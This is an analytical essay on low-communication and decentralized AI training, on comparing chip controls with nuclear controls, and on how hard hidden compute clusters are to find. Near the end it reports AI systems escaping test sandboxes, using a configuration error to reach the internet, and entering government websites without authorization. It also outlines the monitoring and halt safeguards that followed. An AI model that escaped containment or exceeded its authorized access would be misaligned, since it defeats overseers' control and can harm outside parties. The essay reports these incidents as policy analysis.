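The best-known method for training with so few exchanges comes from Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, short for "distributed low-communication" training. It has an inner loop at each site and an outer loop that joins them:

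1. Every site starts a round with the same parameters, θ.
2. Each site trains its own copy on its own share of the data for *H* steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the old ones: Δₘ = θ − θₘ.
4. The sites average these differences: Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_M) ÷ M.
5. An outer update treats the average as if it were a gradient and moves the shared parameters: θ_new = θ − α(Δ + momentum).
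6. Every site copies the new parameters and starts the next round.

The number α sets the size of the outer update. Momentum carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds, which works much better than simply averaging the sites' parameters.

DiLoCo differs mathematically from ordinary training because the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains that the more steps the copies take separately, the less their average resembles the update that closely linked chips would have made. In the original experiments, performance dropped only slightly, even with 500 steps between exchanges.

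Adding sites makes the loss worse. Epoch AI used results from Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, to estimate that a run split over eight sites needs 1.5 times as many operations for the same quality. If every further eightfold increase costs the same again:

extra operations for N sites = 1.5^(log₈ N)

The factor is about 6 for 10,000 sites. Epoch calls this a naive extrapolation because nobody has tested the method near that scale.

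### Sending less, and waiting less

Researchers have since cut the traffic much further. The original DiLoCo reduces average traffic but still sends everything in one burst. Streaming DiLoCo divides the model into pieces and sends them at different times while training continues. When it also uses 4-bit numbers, it needs about a hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary data parallelism, according to Epoch AI.

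SparseLoCo sends only the largest changes. It divides the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and picks 64 from each. Every value takes 2 bits, plus 12 bits to record its position:

(4,096 × 32 bits) ÷ (64 × 14 bits) ≈ 146

Each exchange therefore involves 146 times less data than sending every value at 32 bits. Each site saves whatever it left out and adds it to later updates, so small changes eventually get included.

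*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google DeepMind and Google Research, describes Google's latest version of DiLoCo, which is designed to handle broken and slow chips. It splits the chips into groups called learners, which train at their own pace. A central program collects updates from whichever learners are ready, waits briefly for others, and gives more weight to updates from learners that have processed more data. If a fault stops one learner, the others keep training.

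The team simulated clusters in which each chip fails once a year, about eleven times Meta's rate. This is the share of the time that the chips would spend on useful work:

| Chips | Ordinary training | Ordinary training that drops faulty groups | Eight learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 72% | 88% | 98% |
| 600,000 | 38% | 69% | 94% |
| 2.4 million | 18% | 40% | 80% |

The method would help most with a very large number of old chips, where faults are frequent. It can also combine old and new chips. Google trained a small model on two types of its TPU chips, some of which ran up to 18 percent slower than the others. When every learner had to wait for the slowest, the chips were busy 84 percent of the time. With this method they never stopped, and the model did about as well on tests.

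Google found that training with eight learners matched ordinary training for models with up to 9 billion parameters. This may still be consistent with Epoch's factor of 1.5, because benchmark scores are noisy and a run with a third less effective computing power might score only slightly worse. Google also reports that its method compares better with ordinary training as models grow. The loss at frontier scale could therefore be smaller than Epoch's formula suggests, though frontier models are much larger than the ones Google tested.

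These methods all need every site to hold the whole model, whereas pipeline parallelism gives each site only a few of its layers. The sites must then constantly pass intermediate results to one another, so the method depends on compressing them. In the Orion-100B test of June 2026, the company Macrocosmos split a 100-billion-parameter model across single A100s in five American data centers. It compressed each transfer from 140.6 megabytes to 2.2, and the chips trained the model about 65 percent as fast as they would have side by side.

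Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from its successes, is easier to spread across sites. Most of the work is generating the attempts, and a site can do that with a slightly outdated copy of the model. Prime Intellect, an American company, trained INTELLECT-2 this way using more than 800 nodes. As developers devote more of their computing power to reinforcement learning, a larger share of training can happen far from the main site.

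### The largest runs over the internet

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, which gives these totals:

| Run | Reported | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Late 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14 |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Up to 20 at a time |
| Orion-100B | June 2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | 48 single chips in 5 data centers |
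| Pluralis-8B | July 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 330 contributors |

Orion-100B has the most parameters but was only a demonstration. Macrocosmos stopped the training run after about two days to save money. At the speed the run reached, training on a trillion tokens would have taken about three and a half years.

Covenant-72B is the largest of these by operations. Anyone with at least eight B200s could join, and at least 70 participants did so over the whole run (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026). A blockchain system paid them, and a checking program tested whether their updates improved the model. The sites trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent 70 seconds exchanging updates, so the chips were computing 94.5 percent of the time. For INTELLECT-1, a much smaller model, the figure was 82 percent.

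Covenant-72B's performance was respectable but dated. It scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against 65.6 percent for Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model trained on nearly twice as many tokens. Better training data may explain part of the difference. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, thought users would have been pleased with such a model in 2023 or 2024. Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model that Nous Research had trained earlier over the internet, scored 24.2 percent, about the same as guessing.

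The whole network was also tiny by frontier standards. With 20 sites, each round processed about 236 million tokens in 21 minutes:

236 × 10⁶ tokens × 6 × 72 × 10⁹ operations ÷ 1,270 seconds ≈ 8 × 10¹⁶ operations per second

About 200 H100s in one room could do that at 40 percent utilization. Colossus 2, which could do 10²⁷ operations in 25 days, is nearly 6,000 times as fast.

Even a modest project can do a larger training run when its chips are in one place. Marin, an open research effort that began at Stanford, started training a model in August 2026 with computing power donated by the foundation of Jensen Huang and his wife. The model has 535 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them for each token. Pretraining was due to finish on December 1, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). Huxiu's *Stanford launches Marin project* (2026,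 in Chinese) reports that 792 chips were planned to do about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations in three months. That is more than five times the computation used to train Covenant-72B.

### Can internet training catch up?

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet were about a thousand times smaller than the largest frontier runs. The internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier runs. If both trends held, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years.

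Decentralized training still lagged far behind the frontier in 2026, when Covenant-72B used about a thousandth of Grok 4's training compute. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 had about 16 months earlier. That is growth of a little under fivefold a year, no faster than the frontier's. Grok 4 is probably no longer the largest run, but developers rarely publish their totals. If frontier compute has kept growing at its usual rate since mid-2025, the gap is now closer to a factor of ten thousand.

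Epoch also asked how much computing power such a network could ever attract:

| Comparison | Possible training run | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulated proteins | 2 × 10²⁵ operations | The network matches its peak speed for 100 days |
| Bitcoin mining | 3 × 10²⁷ operations | The network attracts as much equipment, worth about $30 billion |

The size of Folding@home suggests that networks for training AI over the internet could grow to at most about 30 times their current size, while the size of Bitcoin's network suggests a limit of about 3,000 times. Epoch concluded that bandwidth probably wouldn't prevent a frontier-scale training run, but that these networks were unlikely to gather enough chips for one this decade.

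The Bitcoin comparison seems to overstate how easily a decentralized training network could attract chips. Bitcoin machines can only mine, so their owners will join any network that pays more than the electricity costs. The owner of an AI chip can rent it to an ordinary customer, and while chips are scarce, a network would have to pay close to the market rate for them. Training over slow links would then waste some of the computing power it had paid for, so a company with billions of dollars to spend would do better to build a data center.

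### One company or many owners

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two meanings of "decentralized training". One is a large cloud company training a model across several of its own data centers. The other is a community of people or small firms pooling their chips over the internet.

Big companies already split training across data centers. Google trained its Gemini models across more than one, and Nvidia has tested training between two sites 1,000 km apart. They do this mainly because it is easier to find a few hundred megawatts of electricity in each of many places than several gigawatts in one.

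Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* works through an extreme example. It imagines 23 sites in the eastern United States with 10 gigawatts between them, joined by 4,800 km of dedicated fiber. They could do 5 × 10²⁸ operations in 100 days, a hundred times as many as Grok 4 took. Epoch assumes a model with 72 trillion parameters and links that carry 6 million gigabits a second:

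time to share an update = 0.024 s for the signal to travel + (72 × 10¹² × 16 bits ÷ 6 × 10¹⁵ bits per second) ≈ 0.22 s

Each batch would take nearly 5 seconds to process, so the sites could share updates after every step, without needing DiLoCo, and lose less than 5 percent of their time. The network would cost about $410 million, under 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers.

This depends on batches of about 1.1 billion tokens, compared with 63 million for DeepSeek-V3. Without much larger batches, data movement could limit training runs above roughly 2 × 10²⁸ operations even in conventional clusters, according to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*.

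A company could also save on fiber by using DiLoCo. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Google used it to train a model with 12 billion parameters across four American regions over links of only 2 to 5 gigabits a second, and that the model matched one trained in a single data center.

Like these companies, a government trying to hide a training run would own all the chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest it could split 100,000 H100s among 20 sites of 5,000, which would be harder to find than one large site. They think that if this raised the cost by 30 percent, a state could easily afford it. Epoch's formula gives a larger penalty of about 80 percent for 20 sites, but a determined state could probably afford that too.

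The two kinds of decentralized training get around different chokepoints:

| Chokepoint | One company's linked data centers | Many owners' pooled chips |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines and leading fabs | Still needs them | Still need them for modern chips |
| HBM and advanced packaging | Still needs them | Can avoid them with gaming cards |
| Licenses for large chip exports | Still needs them for chips sent to restricted places | May avoid them if each owner has few chips |
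| Cloud companies' checks on customers | Doesn't face them, because it owns the chips | Don't face them if they own the chips |

Gaming cards are the most interesting exception. They use ordinary graphics memory, and millions of people own one. The fastest cards have needed a US license for export to China since 2023, but slower ones haven't. Gaming cards can train a language model together, as Pluralis-8B shows. *Agora* (2026) reports that most of the 330 contributors' machines had consumer chips, and that the model learned almost as well as it would have in a data center.

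But about 19 H100s could have done the work of Pluralis-8B's 40-day training run in the same time. At that rate of work per contributor, matching Grok 4 in 100 days would take more than 2.5 million contributors, before counting any extra losses from having so many.

Pooling rented chips could be more practical for a Chinese developer. The American rule of November 2026 requires a license for a data center that supplies Chinese companies with more than the equivalent of 758 H100s. A training run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days needs about 29,000 H100s in one place. Split among data centers at the limit, it would need about 70,000 H100s in 90 data centers, given the losses in Epoch's formula. This would probably be illegal because the data centers would be linked, but it would be as hard to detect as any other split order.

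Neither kind of decentralized training increases the supply of chips. A Chinese company that linked all its data centers could train one model on every Huawei processor it owned, but the number of processors would still be limited by what SMIC and the memory makers could supply. The chips in volunteers' gaming cards also come from outside fabs, mostly TSMC's, so expanding a volunteer network a thousandfold would soon mean competing with everyone else for the same production.

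## How small a violation can be, and whether it would be found

A violator needs some minimum number of chips, however it gets them. The smaller that number is as a share of the world's supply, the less leakage the controls can tolerate.

### One bomb and one cluster

One bomb takes about 6.06 tonnes of natural uranium. Mines produced 60,213 tonnes in 2024, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Production by Country*, so one bomb needs about 0.01 percent of a year's output. The world had 20.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which gives this comparison:

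| What the violator needs | Share of world supply |
|---|---|
| 100,000 H100-equivalents | 0.5% |
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 0.05% |
| Uranium for one bomb | 0.01% |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 0.005% |
| 16 H100-equivalents | 0.00008% |

A cluster of 100,000 AI chips takes about 50 times as large a share of world chip supply as a bomb takes of the world's nuclear material, which is good for chip controls. But anyone who can do harm with fewer than about 2,000 chips needs a smaller share of world supply than a bomb-maker does.

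The last row comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The agreement it proposes would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Both sides of the comparison have since grown. Mining Technology estimates that uranium production rose 6.1 percent in 2025, to about 63,900 tonnes. AI computing capacity grew much faster, by a factor of 2.6 in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At that rate the world will end 2026 with about 52.5 million H100-equivalents, which is plausible given that Nvidia alone was expected to add 23 million. The point where the comparison reverses then moves up:

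6.06 ÷ 63,900 × 52.5 million ≈ 5,000 H100-equivalents

So as the world makes more chips, a cluster of any given size becomes a smaller part of the total and easier to overlook.

There is a flaw in this comparison, because it sets one year's flow of uranium against the whole stock of chips. Other pairings put the reversal elsewhere:

| One bomb's needs as a share of | Compared with | Shares are equal at |
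|---|---|---|
| A year's uranium mining | All AI chips at the end of 2026 | 5,000 H100-equivalents |
| A year's uranium mining | AI chips added during 2026 | 3,100 |
| The world's highly enriched uranium | All AI chips at the end of 2026 | 1,200 |
| Uranium in known deposits | All AI chips at the end of 2026 | 40 |

The last row uses the 7.8 million tonnes of identified resources in the World Nuclear Association's *World Uranium Mining Production*. Ore in the ground is a poor match for finished chips. Highly enriched uranium is a better one because thieves could use it at once, as they could the chips. Still, in all four rows, a cluster of 100,000 chips takes a larger share than a bomb, and a cluster of 16 takes a smaller one.

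### What a cluster of each size can do

Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². They assume that an H100 does about 10¹⁵ useful 8-bit operations a second, 2.5 times the speed in the earlier examples. At that speed, training would take:

| H100-equivalents | 10²⁴ operations | 5 × 10²⁶ operations (Grok 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 58 days |
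| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 1.6 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 16 years |
| 100 | 117 days | 160 years |
| 16 | 2 years | 1,000 years |

With 1,000 chips, a violator could exceed the proposed limit in under two weeks but couldn't come close to matching the largest known training run. The size of the smallest possible violation therefore depends heavily on where a rule sets the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten compared four proposals that would ban training above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference.

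Scher and colleagues chose the low end because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. Their limit would have ruled out DeepSeek's R1, a freely downloadable model released in January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

### A falling requirement and a rising one

Unlike the uranium in a bomb, the computing power needed for a given AI capability keeps falling as algorithms improve:

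operations needed after *t* years = operations needed now ÷ 3ᵗ

The factor of three comes from a 2024 study that Scher and colleagues cite. At that rate, a job that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 33,000 after one year, 11,000 after two and 3,700 after three. After eight years it would need about 15, which would be below the proposed 16-chip limit.

The world's stock of chips is also growing, so the share a violator needs falls even faster. If both trends continue, that share shrinks by a factor of 3 × 2.6, or 7.8, every year. The 0.5 percent that 100,000 chips represented at the end of 2025 would become about 0.008 percent by the end of 2027, slightly less than a bomb's share of uranium mining. So for any fixed capability, chips may keep their advantage over uranium in this comparison for only about two years.

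The trend could easily be faster or slower than that, and algorithms also improve in jumps. According to the same 2024 study, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the operations needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. That equals nearly two years of average progress, and an inspector might have had little warning of it.

However, matching the best models is getting harder because the largest training runs keep growing about fivefold a year. Epoch AI found that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and it now puts the largest site, Colossus 2, at 1.1 million H100-equivalents. That is about 2 percent of the estimated world stock at the end of 2026. The record in September 2024 was 100,000, or about 1.5 percent of the world stock at the end of that year, based on Epoch AI's estimate that the stock tripled in 2025. The share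 of the world's stock needed to match the largest site has therefore held steady or risen slightly.

Chip controls look much stronger against a rival that wants to lead than against someone who wants one particular dangerous ability. A country that wants the best military AI has to keep up with rivals that keep improving, and it can't do that with a few thousand chips. A criminal who wants a model good enough to break into hospital computers needs a roughly fixed level of skill, which gets cheaper to reach every year. That level may rise if hospitals improve their defenses in the meantime. Sastry and colleagues hope for this, and argue that society should use large, governable clusters to prepare defenses before small, ungovernable ones reach the same capabilities.

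Better algorithms also change the value of chips that nobody is monitoring. A stockpile shrinks as a share of the world's computing power, but it can do more in absolute terms. Suppose 9 percent of the chips fail each year, as at Meta's rate, and algorithms become three times as efficient:

yearly change in what the stockpile can do = 0.91 × 3 ≈ 2.7

After three years, 10,000 chips could do a job that would have needed about 200,000 at the start. Scher and colleagues therefore reject tracking only new chips and waiting for the old ones to become irrelevant. They also want governments to restrict research into better algorithms. They admit that such restrictions are normally a bad idea, but without them the smallest number of chips worth monitoring would keep falling until even ordinary home computers had to be monitored.

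### Copying a trained model

These figures all assume that the violator has to train a model, but it may be able to copy one instead. Sastry and colleagues consider this a significant limit of the nuclear analogy. Someone with a bomb design still has to get fissile material, which is the hardest part of the work. Pakistan needed years to enrich its uranium even with A. Q. Khan's stolen designs. But a trained model's parameters let their holder skip training, the most expensive step, and running the model takes only moderate skill.

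Training DeepSeek's V3 took 2,048 H800s about 57 days, but the finished model fits in the memory of eight H20s. Those eight chips count as 1.2 H100-equivalents, far below even a 16-chip limit.

Developers also give many models away. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, and the best of these are not far behind the best closed models:

| Source | What it compared | Gap |
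|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, June 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyberattack skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyberattack skills | 6 to 7 months |

The June figure is from Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), which found the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and found a narrower gap than the 6 to 10 months it had measured for earlier open-weight models. GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from February 2026 on narrow tasks and one from November 2025 on longer simulated attacks. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

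A gap of a few months between closed and open models can matter a great deal when the closed models improve suddenly, as they did in cyberattack skills in April 2026. But because the gap is so short, a violator may gain little by training its own model. At the average rate of algorithmic progress, waiting six months would reduce the computing power needed for training by a factor of 1.7. If someone publishes an equally good model in that time, the violator doesn't need to train one.

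Distillation can provide part of this benefit even when a model's parameters are secret. A developer collects a strong model's answers and trains another model to imitate them. In January 2025, DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples prepared with R1 to improve six smaller models, the smallest with only 1.5 billion parameters. That month, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

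Those are accusations from competitors, and they don't show how much distillation improved the Chinese models. An imitation usually falls short of the original, and a company can block accounts it suspects. Still, distillation lets a developer with few chips benefit from the computing power someone else used for training. Nuclear technology has nothing similar, since owning one bomb doesn't make the fissile material for the next one any cheaper.

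Chip controls still have some effect after a model has spread. One server can run a copy for a limited number of users, but a company with millions of users, or a government that wants a hundred thousand AI agents working at once, needs a large data center. Controls can therefore limit how much people do with a copied model, though they can't stop people from having it. Scher and colleagues want to stop training before a dangerous model exists because afterwards governments would also have to control the running of models, which would require much more intrusive monitoring.

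### Where enforcement fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the work of enforcing a limit on AI computing power into three tasks:

- **Preventing escape:** making sure that monitored data centers don't break the rules.
- **Preventing uncontrolled acquisition:** making sure that every new chip goes to a monitored data center.
- **Detecting hidden capacity:** finding existing chips that nobody has declared.

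For each task they look for the enforcement breaking point, the amount of computing power below which the available measures stop working.

They expect monitoring to keep working fairly well as the limit falls. Inspectors check each chip separately, and if they can't tell what a site is doing, they can cut its power. Tracking new chips should also keep working, because so few companies can make them. In the worst case, governments could stop production.

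Finding undeclared chips is the first task to fail. Inspectors start the other two tasks with chips they already know about, but here they have to find the site itself, and a smaller site has fewer workers, uses less power and leaves fewer records. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only what is technically possible, not how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Political problems could easily make the other two tasks fail before physical limits prevent inspectors from finding undeclared chips.

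Sales records can narrow the search. Epoch AI has already tied more than three-quarters of the world's H100-equivalents to known owners, and Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. That is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, but a high one, since only two known data centers are that large. The records also leave out smuggled chips, which may be the ones most likely to be used in a violation.

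Knowing who owns the chips doesn't reveal where they are either. When Koopmanschap and Barten wrote, Epoch AI had identified the sites of only about 15 percent of the world's AI chips. That share had risen to 44 percent, at 86 sites, by September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives 46 percent for December 3, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent.

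That is impressive for a small research institute using mostly public sources. Its researchers start from news reports, company announcements and earlier research, then check permits and satellite images for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. The method worked even for Huawei's Horinger site in China. But they mainly look for big sites, and they warn that they may be missing many data centers below 100 megawatts, which could add up to a lot of computing power. The 46 percent is also weak evidence of how well they would find deliberately hidden sites, because most of these owners weren't trying to hide.

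### What a satellite can find

Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can reliably find data centers above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. Newer chips haven't changed that number much. At the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, 10 megawatts of computing equipment provides about 12,000.

Heat makes these sites visible. A 10-megawatt data center can fit into about 2,000 square meters, but it needs cooling equipment that would normally serve a much larger building. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. A one-megawatt data center's cooling equipment looks much like that of a hospital or supermarket.

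The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study, in which Joshua Clymer trained a program to recognize data centers in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 megawatts in its test and missed all four below. Four is a very small sample, and intelligence agencies may do much better. But Epoch AI points out that Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet each can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's own chips. So a large site won't necessarily stand out, although Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as chips use more power.

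Electricity records have a similar limit. The world has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to visit. It has 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary businesses also use that much power. A screening program that checked a million such businesses and wrongly flagged one in a thousand would produce 1,000 false alarms, and inspectors would have to investigate them all to find one hidden cluster.

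Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that most sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents can be found if nobody is trying to hide them, but the two can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000. At the end of 2025, about 2,000 H100-equivalents made up the same share of world chip supply as a bomb-maker's uranium did of world uranium supply. A satellite search would therefore miss many clusters that take a larger share of world supply than a bomb-maker's uranium does.

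Scher and colleagues reach a similar view of satellites but are more hopeful about other methods. They rate supply records and inspections as very useful down to about 100 chips, and whistleblowers as very useful to foreign governments at every size. They set out a timetable for bringing clusters under control after an agreement starts:

| Size of cluster | Target for registering it | Time it needs for 10²⁴ operations |
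|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |

Each target falls at about the time a cluster of that size could finish a banned training run. The timetable is only a plan, and it assumes governments have already spent some time looking. A delay of a few weeks would let an undeclared cluster of 1,000 chips break the limit.

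Scher and Thiergart think governments should mainly track chips from the factory rather than rely on finding secret data centers. Decentralized training strengthens their case, because a violator can combine several sites that each look too small to matter. The chokepoints also help, because a few factories are much easier to watch than every building with a large electricity bill. But this approach works only for chips that governments track from the start, and tens of millions have already left the factory.

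### Natanz, Fordow and the plants found late

Governments have searched for secret enrichment plants for decades, with mixed results:

| Plant | When it became public | How | Was it enriching uranium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarmiya, Iraq | 1991 | Inspections and defectors, after the Gulf War | Yes, in small amounts |
| Natanz, Iran | 2002 | An exiled opposition group announced it | No |
| Fordow, Iran | 2009 | Iran declared it days before Western leaders revealed it | No |
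| Yongbyon, North Korea | 2010 | North Korea showed it to a visiting American scientist | North Korea said yes |

Iran's two plants are the encouraging cases. Natanz became public almost four years before Iran tested its first full cascade. American, British and French intelligence services had been watching Fordow before Iran declared it, and the plant didn't begin enriching uranium until late 2011. Yongbyon is more worrying because satellites had monitored that nuclear complex for years. The list also leaves out any plant that nobody has found, so it can't show what fraction of secret plants are discovered.

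Defectors, opposition groups and intelligence services did much of the detection in these cases. This fits Scher and colleagues' view that human sources remain useful after satellites stop being effective.

Large data centers are much easier to see than centrifuge plants. A 10-megawatt data center covering 2,000 square meters uses 5,000 watts per square meter, about 30 times as much as a centrifuge plant and half as much as the old gaseous diffusion plants. The small covert centrifuge plant that Wood and colleagues described would cover 500 square meters and use only about 80 kilowatts, roughly as much as 80 H100s. A violator who needs tens of thousands of chips is therefore easier to find than one who runs a secret enrichment plant, but a violator who needs fewer than a hundred chips may not be.

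Late discovery is a bigger problem with AI, however. When the world learned about Natanz, Iran still had years of work to do, which left time for inspections, sanctions and negotiations. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 117 days. If inspectors arrived a week later, they could seize the chips, but the owner might already have copied the model elsewhere.

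## Why chip control does not settle misalignment at leading developers

A hidden cluster is dangerous because someone has broken a rule to build it. Misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend, could happen in a data center that has broken no rule at all. Controls on who gets chips may miss it, for these reasons:

1. Export controls keep chips from outsiders, mainly Chinese companies.
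2. The developers closest to dangerous capabilities aren't outsiders. They already have chips, and most are American, under the government with the most influence over the chokepoints.
3. One of those developers could build a misaligned system.
4. Keeping chips from outsiders wouldn't prevent that.

If chip controls eliminated every AI chip in China, including smuggled ones, the world would lose about 9 percent of its AI computing power, based on Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025. Colossus 2 could still finish a training run of 10²⁷ operations in 25 days.

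Proliferation is a problem of who has a dangerous capability, while misalignment is a problem of whether its owner can control it. The two overlap, because an outsider with enough chips could also build a misaligned system. If each of *n* developers has the same chance *p* of doing so, and they succeed or fail independently:

chance of at least one misaligned system = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose each developer has an independent 10 percent chance of building a misaligned system, a figure invented for illustration. The chance that at least one does so is 41 percent with five developers and 34 percent with four. Cutting off one developer's chips therefore lowers the risk, but most of it remains. Real developers also use similar training methods. If those methods cause misalignment, removing one company may only change who makes the mistake and when.

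People disagree most about how likely the third step is. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think developers are not on track to solve alignment before they build superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at everything, though most respondents put the chance lower.

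The incidents of 2026 were much smaller, but they happened at a leading company with lawful chips. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its sandbox, an isolated computing environment for testing. According to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), OpenAI later disclosed that some of its AI agents had exceeded their instructions, for example by entering government websites without authorization. In November, California sued the company over at least 80 escapes from testing environments. These incidents don't show that a model had long-term aims of its own, because a system that is too persistent at its assigned task could behave the same way.

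### Arsenals and reactors

Nuclear controls have a similar gap. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes five nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. The treaty requires inspections in member states without nuclear weapons, but no inspector counts the warheads of the five.

The treaty took effect in 1970. By 1986 the five countries' combined arsenals had grown from roughly 38,000 warheads to about 70,000. The Soviet Union accounted for most of the growth, while the American arsenal shrank a little. Supplier controls did not affect these changes, because both countries could produce all the fissile material they wanted.

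The large reductions in nuclear arsenals came later, and the countries that owned the weapons negotiated them. The START treaty of 1991 limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 6,000 deployed warheads each, on 1,600 missiles and bombers. Inspectors made hundreds of visits in its first few years. Neither side could have cut off the other's uranium, so the treaty depended on both sides wanting the limits and being able to check that the other kept to them.

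Reactor accidents are a closer parallel to misalignment than warheads are, because a warhead does only what someone has ordered. Three Mile Island had an American license when part of its core melted in 1979, and the Soviet Union, which ran Chernobyl, was a founding member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Export controls were irrelevant to both accidents, which depended on how well the reactors' designers, operators and regulators did their jobs.

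### Spending a lead

One reply is that chip controls give careful developers time. If Chinese companies are further behind, an American company can slow down for safety work without losing first place.

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together while everyone else continued, they would probably have a couple of years before others caught up. A developer with a six-month lead gains extra time for safety only if it slows down, which uses up some or all of the lead.

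OpenAI has given up some of its lead by delaying work on its own models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release. The company also put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold. From September 20 to October 1, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after its monitors caught a research model using a configuration error to get limited internet access. It also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent, and the company had to weigh that against unauthorized behavior.

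Even if both pauses had stopped all training, they would add up to only about 25 days, or a seventh of a six-month lead.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out the safeguards that followed. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* summarizes them:

- Models train without live internet access.
- Teams of OpenAI's own models try to break out of the test environments, to find weaknesses.
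- Monitors track everything that frontier research models do, and work stops automatically if one reaches the internet.
- A central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

These measures mostly contain a misaligned model or detect its misbehavior as it happens. They don't give it better aims, which is the harder problem and probably needs much more than 25 days. They still take real work and resources. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, Anthropic argued a few days before OpenAI's announcement that its own safeguards were good enough that it didn't need to slow down, and pointed to a 186-page risk report.

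Anthropic's decision matters because it is one of OpenAI's closest rivals. Chip controls widen the gap between American and Chinese companies but don't affect the gap between two American ones. In 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework under which it may adjust its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, AiNews reported. The competitor most likely to do that is another American company with plenty of chips.

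A lead over China is useful only if the leading companies slow down together or one of them is willing to fall behind the others. OpenAI's pauses show that a company will accept a short delay after a scare, but they are weak evidence that it would accept a delay of several months.

### Using the chokepoints for a halt

Another reply is that the same chokepoints could restrict everyone, including their owners. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would do this, and they say misalignment is the main reason for it. It would work roughly like this:

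1. The United States and China form an Executive Council, on which each has a veto. Other countries can join the agreement, and the council may expand.
2. Within 120 days, each country moves every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into declared sites and gives a technical body a register of the chips.
3. The coalition tracks new chips from the factory. Owners give 14 days' notice before moving any, and a broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors confirm its destruction.
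4. Alongside the ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a lower limit of 10²³ applies to further training of existing models.
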